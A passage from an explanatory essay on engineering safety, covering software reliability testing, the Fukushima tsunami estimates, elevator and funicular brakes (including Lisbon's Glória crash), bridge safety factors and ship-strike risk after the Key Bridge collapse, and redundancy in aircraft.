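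That experiment used fairly unreliable programs, so better ones might still fail independently, but nobody could find out whether they do. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still produce no joint failure, and the engineers would believe the system was a thousand times safer than it was.

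The argument is weaker for slow systems. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a program that receives one input a month could pass the same test in 16 days if each input took a tenth of a second to try. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so their testing can't be sped up this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that measurement is practical in every case. He also warns that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". These views are mostly compatible, since a test can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 hours, which is useful but a hundred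 thousand times short of the target for airliners.

For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and relies on what it calls development assurance. Engineers check that the requirements are correct and complete and that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. They also have to show that the design keeps faults from spreading, so that a mistake in one program does not bring down the airplane. These checks don't produce a failure rate. They are based on the belief that careful work leaves fewer mistakes, which is surely true, but nobody can measure the effect at failure rates as low as one in a billion.

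The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, and meeting the numerical target does not help if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency also does not think that anyone can usefully calculate the probability of a crew error. The analysis may assume that pilots will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload is reasonable. That assumption proved wrong in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

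### Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) misjudged which failures were plausible at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. It chose a site 30 to 35 metres above the sea and dug it down to 10 metres for the first four reactors, mainly to save on pumping cooling water. The seawater pumps were even lower, at 4 metres.

Both levels looked safe because the design tsunami was only 3.1 metres high, the water level at a port 50 kilometres away after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's study of the disaster, common practice was to start from historical records and then add conservative assumptions for rare, extreme events. The plant's designers added none, and their earthquake records went back only about 400 years.

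TEPCO later calculated several higher figures:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Greatest height |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 metres |
| 2008 | A large earthquake in the ocean trench off Fukushima | 15.7 metres |
| 2008–2009 | A model of the tsunami of the year 869 | 9.2 metres |
| 2009 | The standard method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 metres |

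The standard method specified which earthquake sources to use, and the trench directly off Fukushima was not among them because no large earthquake had been recorded there. But in 2002 a government research body had said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench, as TEPCO acknowledges in its account. For the 2008 calculation, the company applied a model of an 1896 earthquake from farther north to the waters off Fukushima. The calculation produced a wave that would flood the ground around the reactors.

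TEPCO raised pump equipment to cope with the tsunami height predicted by the standard method. While it studied the higher estimates further, it did nothing to protect the plant from waves of that height. According to the IAEA, the company's reasons were that there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, other utilities used the same method, and the government's disaster council had declined to plan for such an earthquake. Evidence about the tsunami of 869 was also incomplete, as TEPCO had found deposits in only two of the five holes it had dug along the coast. In 2009 the utilities asked the civil engineers' society to review the earthquake sources, and in August 2010 TEPCO set up a working group on tsunami defences. The regulator had not requested the reassessments, and the evaluation of tsunami safety was not due until 2016.

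On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant to a height of 15.5 metres. The plant lost all its AC power, and the reactor vessels and containments of three units failed. An IAEA mission that year found that the plant had too little defence in depth against tsunamis. Defence in depth means having layers of protection that still work when an outer one fails.

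TEPCO was reasonable to want more research before building a large sea wall, but doing nothing in the meantime is much harder to defend. The company had already made buildings watertight at Fukushima Daini, its other plant 10 kilometres away, in response to the 2002 calculation, and similar work at Daiichi would probably have cost far less than a wall.

The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres to the north, started with an equally poor estimate. When its owner planned the first reactor in 1970, a survey of the literature suggested a tsunami of 2 to 3 metres. The 2011 wave reached 13.8 metres, but the main buildings stood at 14.8 metres, so the plant survived even though the estimate was more than 10 metres too low.

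### Estimated probabilities and bare possibilities

TEPCO relied on history, but it had also calculated a probability. In a trial study in 2006, it estimated the chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. TEPCO regarded this as a test of the method, not as the actual frequency. If it had believed the figure, it might well have felt reassured, since the IAEA gives about 10,000 years as the typical interval for the extreme events that a nuclear plant should withstand.

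The historical record was too short to support an estimate as low as 1 in 100,000 a year. Four hundred years without a great earthquake off Fukushima puts the 95 percent upper bound on the annual rate at 3 ÷ 400, or about 1 in 130. At that rate, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 26 percent chance of experiencing one. This assumes a constant rate, and not every such earthquake would send a 10-metre wave to the plant. Even so, most of the gap between 1 in 130 and 1 in 100,000 came from the model and its assumptions. A low estimate is a good reason to leave a failure out of the design if a long record supports it, but not if it depends on a model that nobody has been able to check.

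Engineers cannot design for every possible failure, because they would never finish. A large meteorite falling into the Pacific could cause a tsunami, but no power company builds a seawall for that. Money spent on remote possibilities can't be spent on likelier ones, and too much caution can itself cause harm.

The earthquake off Fukushima was plausible because the same trench had produced great earthquakes to the north, and the government's researchers saw no reason why one could not happen farther south. When a known mechanism like this could cause very great harm, engineers have enough reason to take the cheaper precautions before anyone can agree on a probability.

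The FAA exempts jammed flight controls from its probability limits because calculating the probability of a jam is impractical. Instead, manufacturers must show that the airplane can keep flying and land with a control stuck in any position it normally reaches. This adds a limited cost, because the requirement covers one particular failure rather than everything that might go wrong.

It may also help against sabotage, which the FAA's guide excludes from the outside events a safety analysis has to consider. An airplane that can land with a jammed rudder can do so whether a loose bolt or a saboteur jammed it, though a saboteur might jam the elevator as well.

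## Elevators: designing so that a broken part does no harm

In the 1850s, hoist ropes broke so regularly that nobody needed a probability estimate to know it could happen. When one broke, the platform fell with whoever was on it. Elisha Otis, a mechanic at a bedstead factory in Yonkers, New York, changed what happened after the rope broke, rather than taking the obvious step of using a stronger rope.

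Otis laid a wagon spring across the top of the platform and tied the rope to its middle. The platform's weight kept the spring bent, which held its ends clear of toothed rails on either side. If the rope broke, the spring straightened and pushed its ends into the teeth. In 1854, at the Crystal Palace exhibition in New York, Otis stood on a raised platform and had the rope cut. The platform dropped a few inches and stopped.

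The device is fail-safe in the same way as the gas heater's valve. Only the pull of the rope holds the spring back, so the device doesn't have to detect a break. However, it works only if the rope goes slack. If a gear broke and the winding drum let the rope run out too fast, the rope could stay tight enough to keep the spring bent all the way down. Modern elevators therefore trigger the same kind of stop when the car moves too fast.

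### The layers of protection

In a traction elevator, steel ropes run from the car up over a grooved wheel, called a sheave, and down to a counterweight. A motor turns the sheave, and friction moves the ropes. Suppose that the car weighs 1,500 kilograms, carries up to 1,000 and travels at 2.5 metres per second. It hangs on six ropes with a combined factor of safety of 12:

- Loaded car: 1,500 + 1,000 = 2,500 kilograms
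- Strength of six ropes: 12 × 2,500 = 30,000 kilograms
- Strength of one rope: 30,000 ÷ 6 = 5,000 kilograms, or twice the loaded car

The European standard, EN 81-20, requires a safety factor of at least 12 for a traction elevator with three or more ropes, and at least 16 if it has two ropes. The American code, ASME A17.1, requires at least three ropes and a safety factor that rises with rope speed, from 7.6 for the slowest passenger elevators to 11.9 for the fastest. At 2.5 metres per second the factor is 10.25, so in an elevator with six ropes, any one of them could hold about 1.7 times the load by itself.

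Ropes lose strength as they bend over the sheave and their wires crack, so these margins have to cover wear until somebody replaces the ropes. They also have to cover the shock of a sudden break, which makes the load bounce. If five of the six ropes snapped at once, the pull on the last one would briefly reach about 4,600 kilograms. A new rope would barely hold, and a badly worn one might not.

The other layers cover what the ropes cannot:

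| Layer | What triggers it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Loss of power | The ropes are intact and grip the sheave |
| Overspeed governor | A car moving at least 15 percent too fast | Its own separate rope is intact |
| Wedges on the car | A pull from the governor's rope | The guide rails are sound |
| Buffer in the pit | A car that travels past the lowest floor | The car is not moving much faster than normal |

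Springs press the brake shut, and an electromagnet holds it open while the car is running. A power cut or a broken wire therefore stops the car. EN 81-20 also requires two sets of the brake's mechanical parts, each able to stop a fully loaded car on its own. But the brake acts on the machinery at the top of the shaft, so it can't stop a car that has become detached from that machinery.

The governor and the wedges deal with that case without electricity. The governor is a wheel turned by a light loop of rope fastened to the car. As the wheel speeds up, weights on it swing outwards. They first operate a switch that cuts the motor's power, and if the car keeps gaining speed, they release a clamp that grips the governor's rope. Because the car is still falling, the stopped rope pulls a lever on the car, and the lever draws steel wedges up against the guide rails. The car's motion then jams the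 wedges tighter.

For the example car, the European standard sets the highest tripping speed at about 3.2 metres per second. A stationary car that lost all its ropes would reach that speed after falling about half a metre. The wedges must then slow a fully loaded car at between 0.2 and 1 times the acceleration of gravity, so it travels another 0.5 to 2.7 metres before stopping, plus the short distance it falls while the mechanism responds.

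The buffer is much weaker than many passengers probably imagine. For this car it needs a stroke of only about 42 centimetres, because the standard is based on a car arriving at no more than 115 percent of normal speed. A car that fell freely for 30 metres would hit the buffer with about 70 times as much energy as a car arriving at that speed. The buffer is meant to stop a car that overshoots the bottom floor, so the other layers have to prevent a real fall.

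The wedges may go unused for decades, so a fault in them could stay hidden just as long. The American code therefore requires yearly tests, and a test with a full load every five years.

### Open doors and upward falls

For most of the twentieth century, the wedges could stop a car only when it was moving down, although an elevator can also accelerate upwards out of control. Designers usually make the counterweight as heavy as the car plus about half its maximum load. In the example, the counterweight is 2,000 kilograms, which is 500 kilograms more than the empty car. If the brake fails, the counterweight drops and the empty car accelerates upwards at about 1.4 metres per second squared. Without friction, the car would be moving at 9 metres per second after 30 metres.

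A car can also creep away from a floor with its doors open while somebody is stepping through them. The governor doesn't prevent this because it acts only when the car is moving too fast, and the car can crush a person long before then. In June 2006, an elevator in a Tokyo apartment block rose with its doors open and killed a 16-year-old boy who was getting out. The brake was designed to hold the car if the power failed, but a fault in the electromagnet had stopped it from opening fully, so its linings rubbed as the car ran and wore down until the brake could no longer hold.

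The American code added protection against both dangers in 2000. European standards covered upward overspeed from 1998 and movement with open doors from 2012. Japan required protection against movement with open doors on new elevators from 2009. Manufacturers can fit a second brake that grips the ropes or the sheave, or wedges that work in both directions. Under EN 81-20, a car that leaves a floor with its doors open must stop within 1.2 metres.

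New rules mostly don't require changes to old elevators. Many older brakes have a single plunger that releases both arms, so one jammed plunger can leave the whole brake open. New York City gave owners until January 1, 2027, to deal with these brakes, more than 25 years after the American code changed.

People can also defeat a sound design. An elevator's door contacts form a chain of switches, and the car should not run unless all of them are closed. In 2011, mechanics working on an elevator in a Madison Avenue office building bypassed this circuit with a wire. The elevator moved up with its doors open and killed a woman who was stepping in. New York City later required older elevators to have equipment that detects a bypassed or faulty door contact.

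### The Empire State Building fall and ordinary deaths

The best-known case of a car falling down its shaft began on July 28, 1945, when a B-25 bomber lost in fog struck the Empire State Building near the 79th floor. Betty Lou Oliver, an elevator operator, fell 75 storeys to the basement in a car whose ropes the crash had damaged. The wedges did not stop the car because the crash had also cut the governor's rope. Wear on the ropes would not have disabled the wedges, but both systems shared a shaft, and a single impact disabled both.

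Oliver survived with a broken back, neck and pelvis. A free fall of about 300 metres would have ended at more than 250 kilometres an hour, so something must have slowed the car. The usual explanation is that air built up beneath it in the tight shaft and that the severed rope piled up in the pit and cushioned the landing, though neither was a safety feature.

Broken ropes account for very few ordinary elevator deaths. In the 1990s and 2000s, elevators and escalators killed about 30 people a year in the United States and seriously injured about 17,000, according to federal records compiled by the Center for Construction Research and Training, a workplace safety organisation. Elevators caused roughly 90 percent of the deaths. About half of those killed were at work, many of them installing or repairing elevators or working near an open shaft. Falls into the shaft were the leading cause, and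 other victims were crushed or struck by moving equipment.

These figures are old but give a sense of scale. An industry estimate from the same period says Americans take 18 billion elevator trips a year. If about 13 passengers die each year, that is about one death per 1.4 billion trips. Most of the remaining danger is at the doorway and in the shaft, which Otis's invention did not address.

### The Glória funicular

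Lisbon's Glória funicular had much less protection against a broken cable. Its two cars, each weighing about 14 tonnes, ran on a steep street and were joined by one cable that passed around a wheel at the top, so they counterbalanced each other. On September 3, 2025, the cable came away from the upper car about six metres into a trip. The car ran downhill, left the rails on a bend and hit a building, killing sixteen people.

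GPIAAF's *Nota Informativa Abertura de Investigação* (2025), the first notice from Portugal's air and rail accident investigators, explains that the designers had planned for the loss of the cable. If the cable went slack, a mechanism on each car was supposed to apply the air-powered brake at full force. A device at the top of the hill was also supposed to cut the electricity, which would apply the same brake. The device at the top worked, and although the investigators had not yet been able to check the mechanism on the cars, the driver quickly applied the air brake and a hand brake anyway.

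The design had two ways to trigger the brakes, but the car did not stop because the brakes were too weak to hold the cars unless the cable was balancing their weight. GPIAAF concluded that the brakes were not a backup for a cable failure. According to the BBC's *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings*, nobody had ever tested the emergency braking system. An elevator inspector who tests the wedges with a full load is looking for this kind of fault.

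The brakes probably slowed the car. O Cidadão's *Cabo do elevador da Glória reprovado no relatório preliminar do acidente* (2025), a news account of GPIAAF's preliminary report, gives an impact speed of 41 to 49 kilometres an hour. A car rolling freely for 170 metres down the line's average slope of 18 percent would reach nearly 90. How the brakes behaved is still in dispute. Euronews (2025) reported that the power cut had disabled the air brake, the reverse of the design GPIAAF described. Portugal's public prosecutors, the Ministério Público, have commissioned tests of the brakes and their grip.

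The broken strands showed that the cable had failed gradually, inside the fitting that attached it to the car. The cable had a breaking strength of about 662 kilonewtons, while the upper car, with 27 people aboard, would have pulled on it with about 28 kilonewtons on the average slope. That is a safety factor of nearly 24, twice what the European standard requires for elevator ropes, but it applies only to an undamaged cable.

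It was also the wrong cable. ECO News' *Lisbon funicular cable uncertified, did not comply with specs says report* (2025) describes how Carris, the city's transport company, came to buy it. In 2022, Carris took the specification for the cables of the Santa Justa lift, a vertical elevator elsewhere in the city, and sent it to suppliers after changing only the diameter. Nobody noticed the mistake when Carris signed the contract or when the cables reached its warehouse. The workers who fitted the first cable in December 2022 found it unusually flexible, and it stretched so much under the weight of the cars that they had to cut off 4.5 metres. Carris's engineers, consulted informally, assumed that it was a permitted alternative.

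The cable was not certified for carrying people and was unsuitable for use with swivels, which the Glória's fittings had. A stranded cable tends to untwist under load, and a swivel allows it to turn. But investigators have not established that the choice of cable caused the break. An identical cable had run on the Glória for 601 days without incident, while this one failed after 337. O Cidadão quotes GPIAAF as certain that other factors were involved. Executive Digest's *Acidente/Elevador* (2026) reports that the final report is now due by the end of March 2027.

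The log for the day of the accident recorded the scheduled inspections as done, but The Portugal News (2025) reports that investigators found evidence that nobody had done them at the times stated. Even a visual check done on time would have missed the break, because inspectors could not see it developing without taking the fitting apart. A magnetic test can find broken wires inside a cable, but auditors later found no evidence that anyone had tested this one after its installation in 2024.

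Those auditors came from CATIM, a Portuguese technical centre for the metalworking industry. They finished their reports in October and November 2025, but opposition councillors received them only on November 18, 2026, after a television programme had revealed them. According to RTP's *Elevador da Glória. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos* (2026), all four lifts covered by the reports had cables that were not certified for carrying people. The Lavra funicular, which used the same type of cable as the Glória, was not safe to operate. An engineering institute had questioned the condition of its cable in February 2023, but the funicular kept running until the day of the crash. On the Bica funicular, somebody had painted over corrosion that an inspection had found in 2022.

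The Santa Justa lift also had unsuitable cables, but the mistake mattered much less there because the lift hangs on 12 of them. The Portugal Brief's *Audits Signed a Year Ago Found Lisbon's Glória, Lavra, Bica and Santa* (2026) reports that CATIM considered the system "more than redundant". The same company made a similar purchasing error on both lifts, but only the Glória depended on a single cable.

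GPIAAF found that the Glória was outside the transport regulator's supervision, and no state body had been checking it. An accredited inspector hired by the operator did examine it during major repairs every four years. A decree published in November 2026 requires funiculars and historic lifts to have the regulator's authorisation. Carris plans to open a replacement for the Glória in 2029.

### Why stopping works

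An elevator's protection depends on having a safe state, which is a car clamped to its rails. The car can stay there for hours while the passengers wait for a mechanic, so designers can respond to very different faults in the same way. They don't have to foresee every cause of a fall, because the wedges will stop a car whether its ropes wore out or an airplane cut them, as long as the mechanism that sets the wedges still works.

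Stopping is not always safe. Passengers who force the doors and climb out between floors can fall into the shaft beneath the car, so codes require an alarm, emergency lighting and a metal apron below the car's doorway. A car stuck between floors can also trap passengers in a fire, so when smoke detectors trigger the fire recall, modern elevators travel to a designated floor and open their doors before shutting down.

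The Glória also had a safe state, standing still on the hill, but its brakes could not stop the car without the cable. The design problem is harder when there is nowhere safe to stop. An airliner's equipment, for example, has to keep working in mid-flight after something breaks.

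## Bridges: safety margins and the loads nobody checked

No matter what breaks, a bridge has to keep carrying its load until someone repairs it, so bridge engineers depend heavily on spare strength. The oldest measure of that strength is the factor of safety.

### The Brooklyn Bridge and its bad wire

John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge in the 1860s, planned cables six times as strong as his calculations required. Engineers of his time could not predict well how a long suspension bridge would behave in a storm or under heavy traffic, and the quality of metal varied a good deal. A factor of six covered these uncertainties without anyone having to estimate them separately.

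The safety margin also made up for a fraud. In 1878 the staff of Washington Roebling, who had succeeded his father as chief engineer, discovered that the wire contractor, J. Lloyd Haigh, was cheating them. Inspectors tested coils of wire at Haigh's works and passed the good ones. On the way to the bridge, Haigh's men swapped these for rejected coils, then took the good wire back to pass the test again. By the time the fraud was discovered, workers had built a lot of bad wire into the cables and could not take it out.

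Washington Roebling calculated that the cables would still be about five times as strong as necessary. He made Haigh add about 150 good wires to each cable, which already had more than 5,000, and left the bad wire where it was. The bridge opened in 1883 and still carries traffic.

A drop from 6 to 5 is a loss of one-sixth of the strength. The same loss would have left cables with a factor of 1.2 no margin at all. Spare strength protects against weakness from any cause, as long as the weakness isn't too large, so Roebling's margin covered fraud even though he hadn't chosen it with fraud in mind. Catching Haigh before he could deliver more bad wire also helped.

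Large safety margins are expensive. On a long bridge, the cables have to hold up their own weight, so some of the steel added for safety only carries other added steel.

### From one factor to a reliability index

The factor of safety compares one figure for strength with one for load, but neither is really fixed. Steel varies from batch to batch, and some days bring more trucks than others. Two bridges with the same factor can therefore have very different chances of failing:

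| | Steady load | Variable load |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strength | 200 | 200 |
| Mean load | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of strength | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of load | 20 | 40 |
| Factor of safety | 2 | 2 |
| Reliability index | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Chance of failure | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 80 |

The standard deviation measures how far a quantity usually strays from its mean. To get the reliability index, engineers look at the gap between strength and load, since the bridge fails if the gap falls below zero. In both columns the gap averages 100. If strength and load vary independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

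- Reliability index = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(variance of strength + variance of load)
- Steady load: 100 ÷ √(400 + 400) = 3.5
- Variable load: 100 ÷ √(400 + 1,600) = 2.2

The reliability index is the number of standard deviations by which the average gap between strength and load exceeds zero, the point of failure. If strength and load both follow a bell curve, each value of the index corresponds to a specific chance of failure.

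Designers rarely calculate the index for each bridge. The committee behind the main American code, first published in 1994, aimed for an index of about 3.5 and chose multipliers to achieve it. In the code's basic case, a designer multiplies most of the bridge's own weight by 1.25 and the traffic load by 1.75, because traffic is harder to predict. If the structure weighs 60 units and traffic adds 40, the bridge needs a strength of 145. If the structure weighs 90 and traffic adds 10, a strength of 130 is enough, whereas a single factor of safety would require the same strength in both cases because the total load is the same.

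The index is only as accurate as its estimates. If both standard deviations in the steady case were 25 instead of 20, the chance of failure would be about 1 in 430, more than ten times as high. The bell curve is also an assumption, and engineers have the least data about its far ends, where failures happen. The calculation covers only the kinds of load that somebody thought to include.

### Tacoma Narrows

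The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 with a main span of 853 metres, then the third longest in the world. An early design stiffened the deck with trusses 7.6 metres deep. Leon Moisseiff, a leading bridge engineer, replaced them with solid girders 2.4 metres deep, which were cheaper and, by his calculations, strong enough to resist the sideways push of the wind.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was strong enough for the loads its designers had checked. But on November 7, 1940, in a wind of about 68 kilometres an hour, the deck began to twist, and an hour later the main span fell. As the deck tilted, the air flow around it changed and pushed it further the way it was already turning. In this motion, which engineers call flutter, each swing took more energy from the wind than the structure could absorb, so the swings grew until the hangers broke.

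More strength would probably only have delayed the collapse. A factor of safety is a structure's strength divided by a fixed load, but here the load grew as the bridge moved.

Moisseiff's calculations left flutter out, but engineers had seen wind wreck suspension bridges. Wind destroyed the deck of the Wheeling bridge in West Virginia in 1854, and John Roebling gave his own bridges trusses and diagonal stays partly to keep them stiff in the wind. Later designers made decks lighter and more slender, and the old failures came to seem irrelevant. The Tacoma deck had bounced noticeably since the bridge opened. F. B. Farquharson, an engineer testing a model of the bridge, had proposed cutting holes in the girders or covering them with curved shields, but the bridge fell within days.

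The replacement, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 10 metres deep and gratings in the roadway that let air through. Designers of long bridges now routinely test models in wind tunnels. The original design needed a check for a different kind of failure rather than a larger safety margin.

### The Silver Bridge

The Silver Bridge, built in 1928 across the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia, hung from chains of steel bars joined by pins through holes at their ends. Each link had two bars side by side, while earlier bridges of this type usually had four or more.

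On December 15, 1967, during the evening rush, one bar broke at a crack about 2.5 millimetres deep. The second bar in the joint then had to carry the whole load, but the uneven pull twisted the joint and the bar slid off the pin. This broke the chain, and the entire bridge fell in about a minute, killing 46 people.

The spare strength in the other links made no difference, because the load had no other way to reach the towers. Every link in a chain like this is a single point of failure. Inspectors could not have seen the crack without taking the joint apart, and the Glória funicular's cable had a similar problem.

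The collapse led Congress to order national inspection standards, and from 1971 inspectors generally had to examine highway bridges at least every two years. Designers later began to identify the steel members whose failure could bring down a bridge and specify tougher steel for them. Inspectors must examine these members from within arm's reach. West Virginia also closed and demolished a bridge of the same design upstream at St. Marys.

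Regular inspection catches rust, cracks and other changes in the bridge. It is much less likely to catch a change in what passes underneath.

### How the Dali lost power

Inspectors examined Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2021 and May 2023. They rated its structure satisfactory and recorded that the equipment protecting its piers from ships was in place and working properly. At about 1:29 a.m. on March 26, 2024, the 300-metre containership Dali hit Pier 17, one of the two piers supporting the central span, and much of the bridge fell into the river.

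In *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, traced the ship's fault to a label on a signal wire in the main switchboard. The label, a printed band, sat too close to the wire's tip and kept the wire from going fully into its terminal. When the wire lost contact, a breaker opened and cut power to the ship's low-voltage equipment. The lights went out and the steering pumps stopped. The pump that cooled the main engine also stopped, and the engine shut down automatically because its water pressure was low.

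That shutdown met the rules in force when the ship was built. It protects the engine from overheating, which makes sense if the ship has room to drift, but the Dali was approaching a pier about 60 metres from the edge of the channel.

The ship had spare equipment, but the crew had set it up in ways that made it less useful:

- A second transformer could have restored low-voltage power within 10 seconds, but its breakers were set to manual. The crew had to close breakers by hand, and the first blackout lasted 58 seconds.
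- The running generators got their fuel from a flushing pump, which was meant for cleaning out the pipes. The proper fuel pumps had backups and restarted automatically after a power cut. The flushing pump did neither, so the generators ran short of fuel and the ship blacked out again.
- The emergency generator took 70 seconds to connect, although international rules allow 45. The likely cause was a switch that did not register in time that an air damper had opened.

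The flushing pump had already caused a blackout in port the day before. This was a near miss involving the same weakness that would cut the power again near the bridge. The NTSB also found that Synergy, the Dali's operator, had failed to stop its crews from using the flushing pump this way on at least one other ship.

The pilots reacted quickly, but without propulsion they could not steer clear. About a minute after the power failed, one of them asked a dispatcher to have the bridge closed. Police officers happened to be at both ends because of roadworks, and they cleared the bridge of traffic 48 seconds before the impact. Nobody warned the seven road workers and one inspector on the bridge, and six of the workers died. The NTSB thinks that if they had been warned when the police were, they might have been able to drive to a section that stayed up.

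### The calculation Maryland did not make

A method for estimating this risk had existed for 33 years. In 1980 a freighter hit the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida and killed 35 people, as the AASHTO Journal's *NTSB Urges Risk Assessments for 68 U.S. Bridges* recounts. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which writes the bridge code, published a guide to designing for ship collisions in 1991. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) describes the guide's main calculation, called Method II. For each pier and each class of ship, engineers multiply five numbers:

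- the number of ships that pass in a year
- the chance that a ship goes off course
- the chance that an off-course ship hits the pier
- the chance that the hit brings down the bridge
- a factor for anything that shields the pier, such as an island

Suppose that 4,000 ships pass a bridge each year, 1 in 10,000 goes off course, 1 in 20 of the stray ships hits a pier, and 1 in 10 collisions causes a collapse. With no shielding, the expected rate is 4,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.002 collapses a year, or one every 500 years on average. The bridge's owner can do little about how many ships pass, but a barrier that stops half the ships heading for the pier halves the risk.

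The method needs only an estimate of how often ships go off course for any reason, so nobody has to foresee a badly placed label.

AASHTO limits a bridge's annual risk of collapse from a ship strike to 1 in 10,000 if the bridge matters to the national road network, and to 1 in 1,000 otherwise. After the Key Bridge collapsed, the NTSB used recent traffic to calculate the bridge's annual risk and got 0.002921, or about 1 in 340. That is almost 30 times the limit for a bridge of its importance. The risk per passage was only about 1 in 1.3 million, but ocean-going ships made 3,775 passages in 2023.

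Piers 17 and 18, on either side of the channel, accounted for 98 percent of the risk. Each had a fender of crushable concrete and timber. The bridge also had four dolphins, freestanding structures in the water meant to stop or deflect a ship, but they were only 8.5 metres across, and the Dali hit the pier without touching any of them.

In the bridge's early years, a containership called the Blue Nagoya lost its steering and hit Pier 17. The fender stopped the ship but was destroyed, and the pier suffered only minor damage. The owner rebuilt the fender to the original design. But the Blue Nagoya was 119 metres long and displaced about a tenth as much as the Dali. As ships grew, especially after the enlarged Panama Canal opened in 2016, that success became less relevant.

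AASHTO advised owners in 1991 and again in 2009 to apply the method to older bridges. Neither AASHTO nor the Federal Highway Administration could require this, because the highway administration's legal power to demand assessments of existing bridges covers only the traffic load they can carry. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the Key Bridge, never did the calculation. The NTSB notes that another Maryland highway agency sat on the committee that developed the 2009 guide, so the authority had little excuse for not knowing about the method.

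In a statement quoted by CBS News, the authority called the collapse "the sole fault of the Dali" and said that the bridge complied with its federal permits. The NTSB agrees that the loose wire was the probable cause of the collision, but it lists the bridge's lack of protection as a contributing cause of the collapse and the deaths. The NTSB's position is more convincing, because ships sometimes lose power and a bridge owner can prepare for that even though the owner isn't to blame for the power loss.

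The NTSB has less support for implying that the calculation could have saved the bridge, because Maryland would still have had to fund the protection and finish building it in time. In hindsight, though, the spending looks worthwhile. The replacement will cost an estimated $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion, so a yearly risk of 0.0029 means an expected loss of about $13 million to $15 million a year, not counting deaths or the closure of the port. The owner of the Delaware Memorial Bridge was already building dolphins about 24 metres across for a little over $90 million. At that price, effective protection for the Key Bridge would have paid for itself in about seven years.

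The collapse also shows the limits of the precautions that followed the Silver Bridge, since backup members in a truss are of little use once the pier beneath it is gone. The Key Bridge had steel members without backups, but the NTSB concluded that they played no part in the collapse.

### The other 68 bridges

The NTSB then looked for other bridges in the same position, completed before 1996 and with piers in the water, enough height for ocean-going ships and at least 100 such ships a year. It found 72. The owners of four had recently assessed the risk and were acting on it or about to, which left 68 bridges with 30 owners. In March 2025 the NTSB urged those 30 owners to do the calculation.

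By November 25, 2025, about half the owners had finished. The NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses* gives the owners' own results, which the NTSB did not check:

| Result | Bridges |
|---|---|
| Under the limit | 22 |
| Over the limit | 14 |
| Still calculating | 32 |

The Brooklyn Bridge was under the limit, but both spans of Maryland's Chesapeake Bay Bridge and Philadelphia's Walt Whitman and Benjamin Franklin bridges were over it. The Golden Gate Bridge was among those still without a result. More than a third of the bridges with completed assessments were over the limit, so it would be unwise to assume that the 32 without results are fine.

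At least one more owner has finished since, bringing the total to at least 37 of the 68 bridges. The Mackinac Bridge Authority's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* gives the Michigan bridge's risk as 0.000097, against a limit of 0.0001. The margin is 3 percent, though the authority's consultants describe the result as "comfortably" within the limit. Because the risk is proportional to the number of ships, a 4 percent increase in traffic would put the bridge over the limit. The consultants estimate that limiting ships to one direction at a time would reduce the risk to 0.000045.

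Bridge owners who get a bad result face years of construction, so the NTSB has also recommended quicker measures. It asked 20 owners to consider warning systems that stop drivers from entering a bridge when a ship is out of control. In Baltimore, police officers were in position to stop traffic only because of the roadworks.

Michael Shields, a Johns Hopkins engineer who led a separate study of ship strikes, says in ARTBA's *second study documents bridges at high risk of being struck by ships* that a ship hitting a bridge is "something we should expect to happen every few years". It was also the most common worst-case scenario in a US Coast Guard review of 11 port areas, coming up in eight of them, according to Schuler (2026), in *Coast Guard Key Bridge Inquiry Finds U.S. Ports Facing Growing Risks*.

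Even a good result goes out of date as ships get larger and more numerous. Coast Guard rules call for a review of critical waterways at least every five years, which should catch such changes. But Schuler reports that 18 of the 41 Coast Guard zones surveyed had no record of completing a review since 2015, and that the programme responsible is 57 staff short, almost a third of the number it needs.

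## Aircraft: spare systems and the failures that defeat them

An airliner has to keep flying after a failure, whereas an elevator can stop and a damaged bridge can be closed. An airliner that loses an engine over the ocean may be hours from a runway. Designers therefore rely on redundancy. A twin-engined airliner can complete a takeoff and land on one engine, and most of its other vital equipment has at least one spare.

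### How much a spare is worth

Engineers call a set of equipment that can do a job by itself a channel. Like the gas heater's valves, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million if they are independent. But suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a common cause, such as contaminated fuel:

- A shared cause disables both: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001
- Both fail for separate reasons: 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081
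- Total: 0.00010081, or about 1 in 9,900

| Channels | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10,000 |

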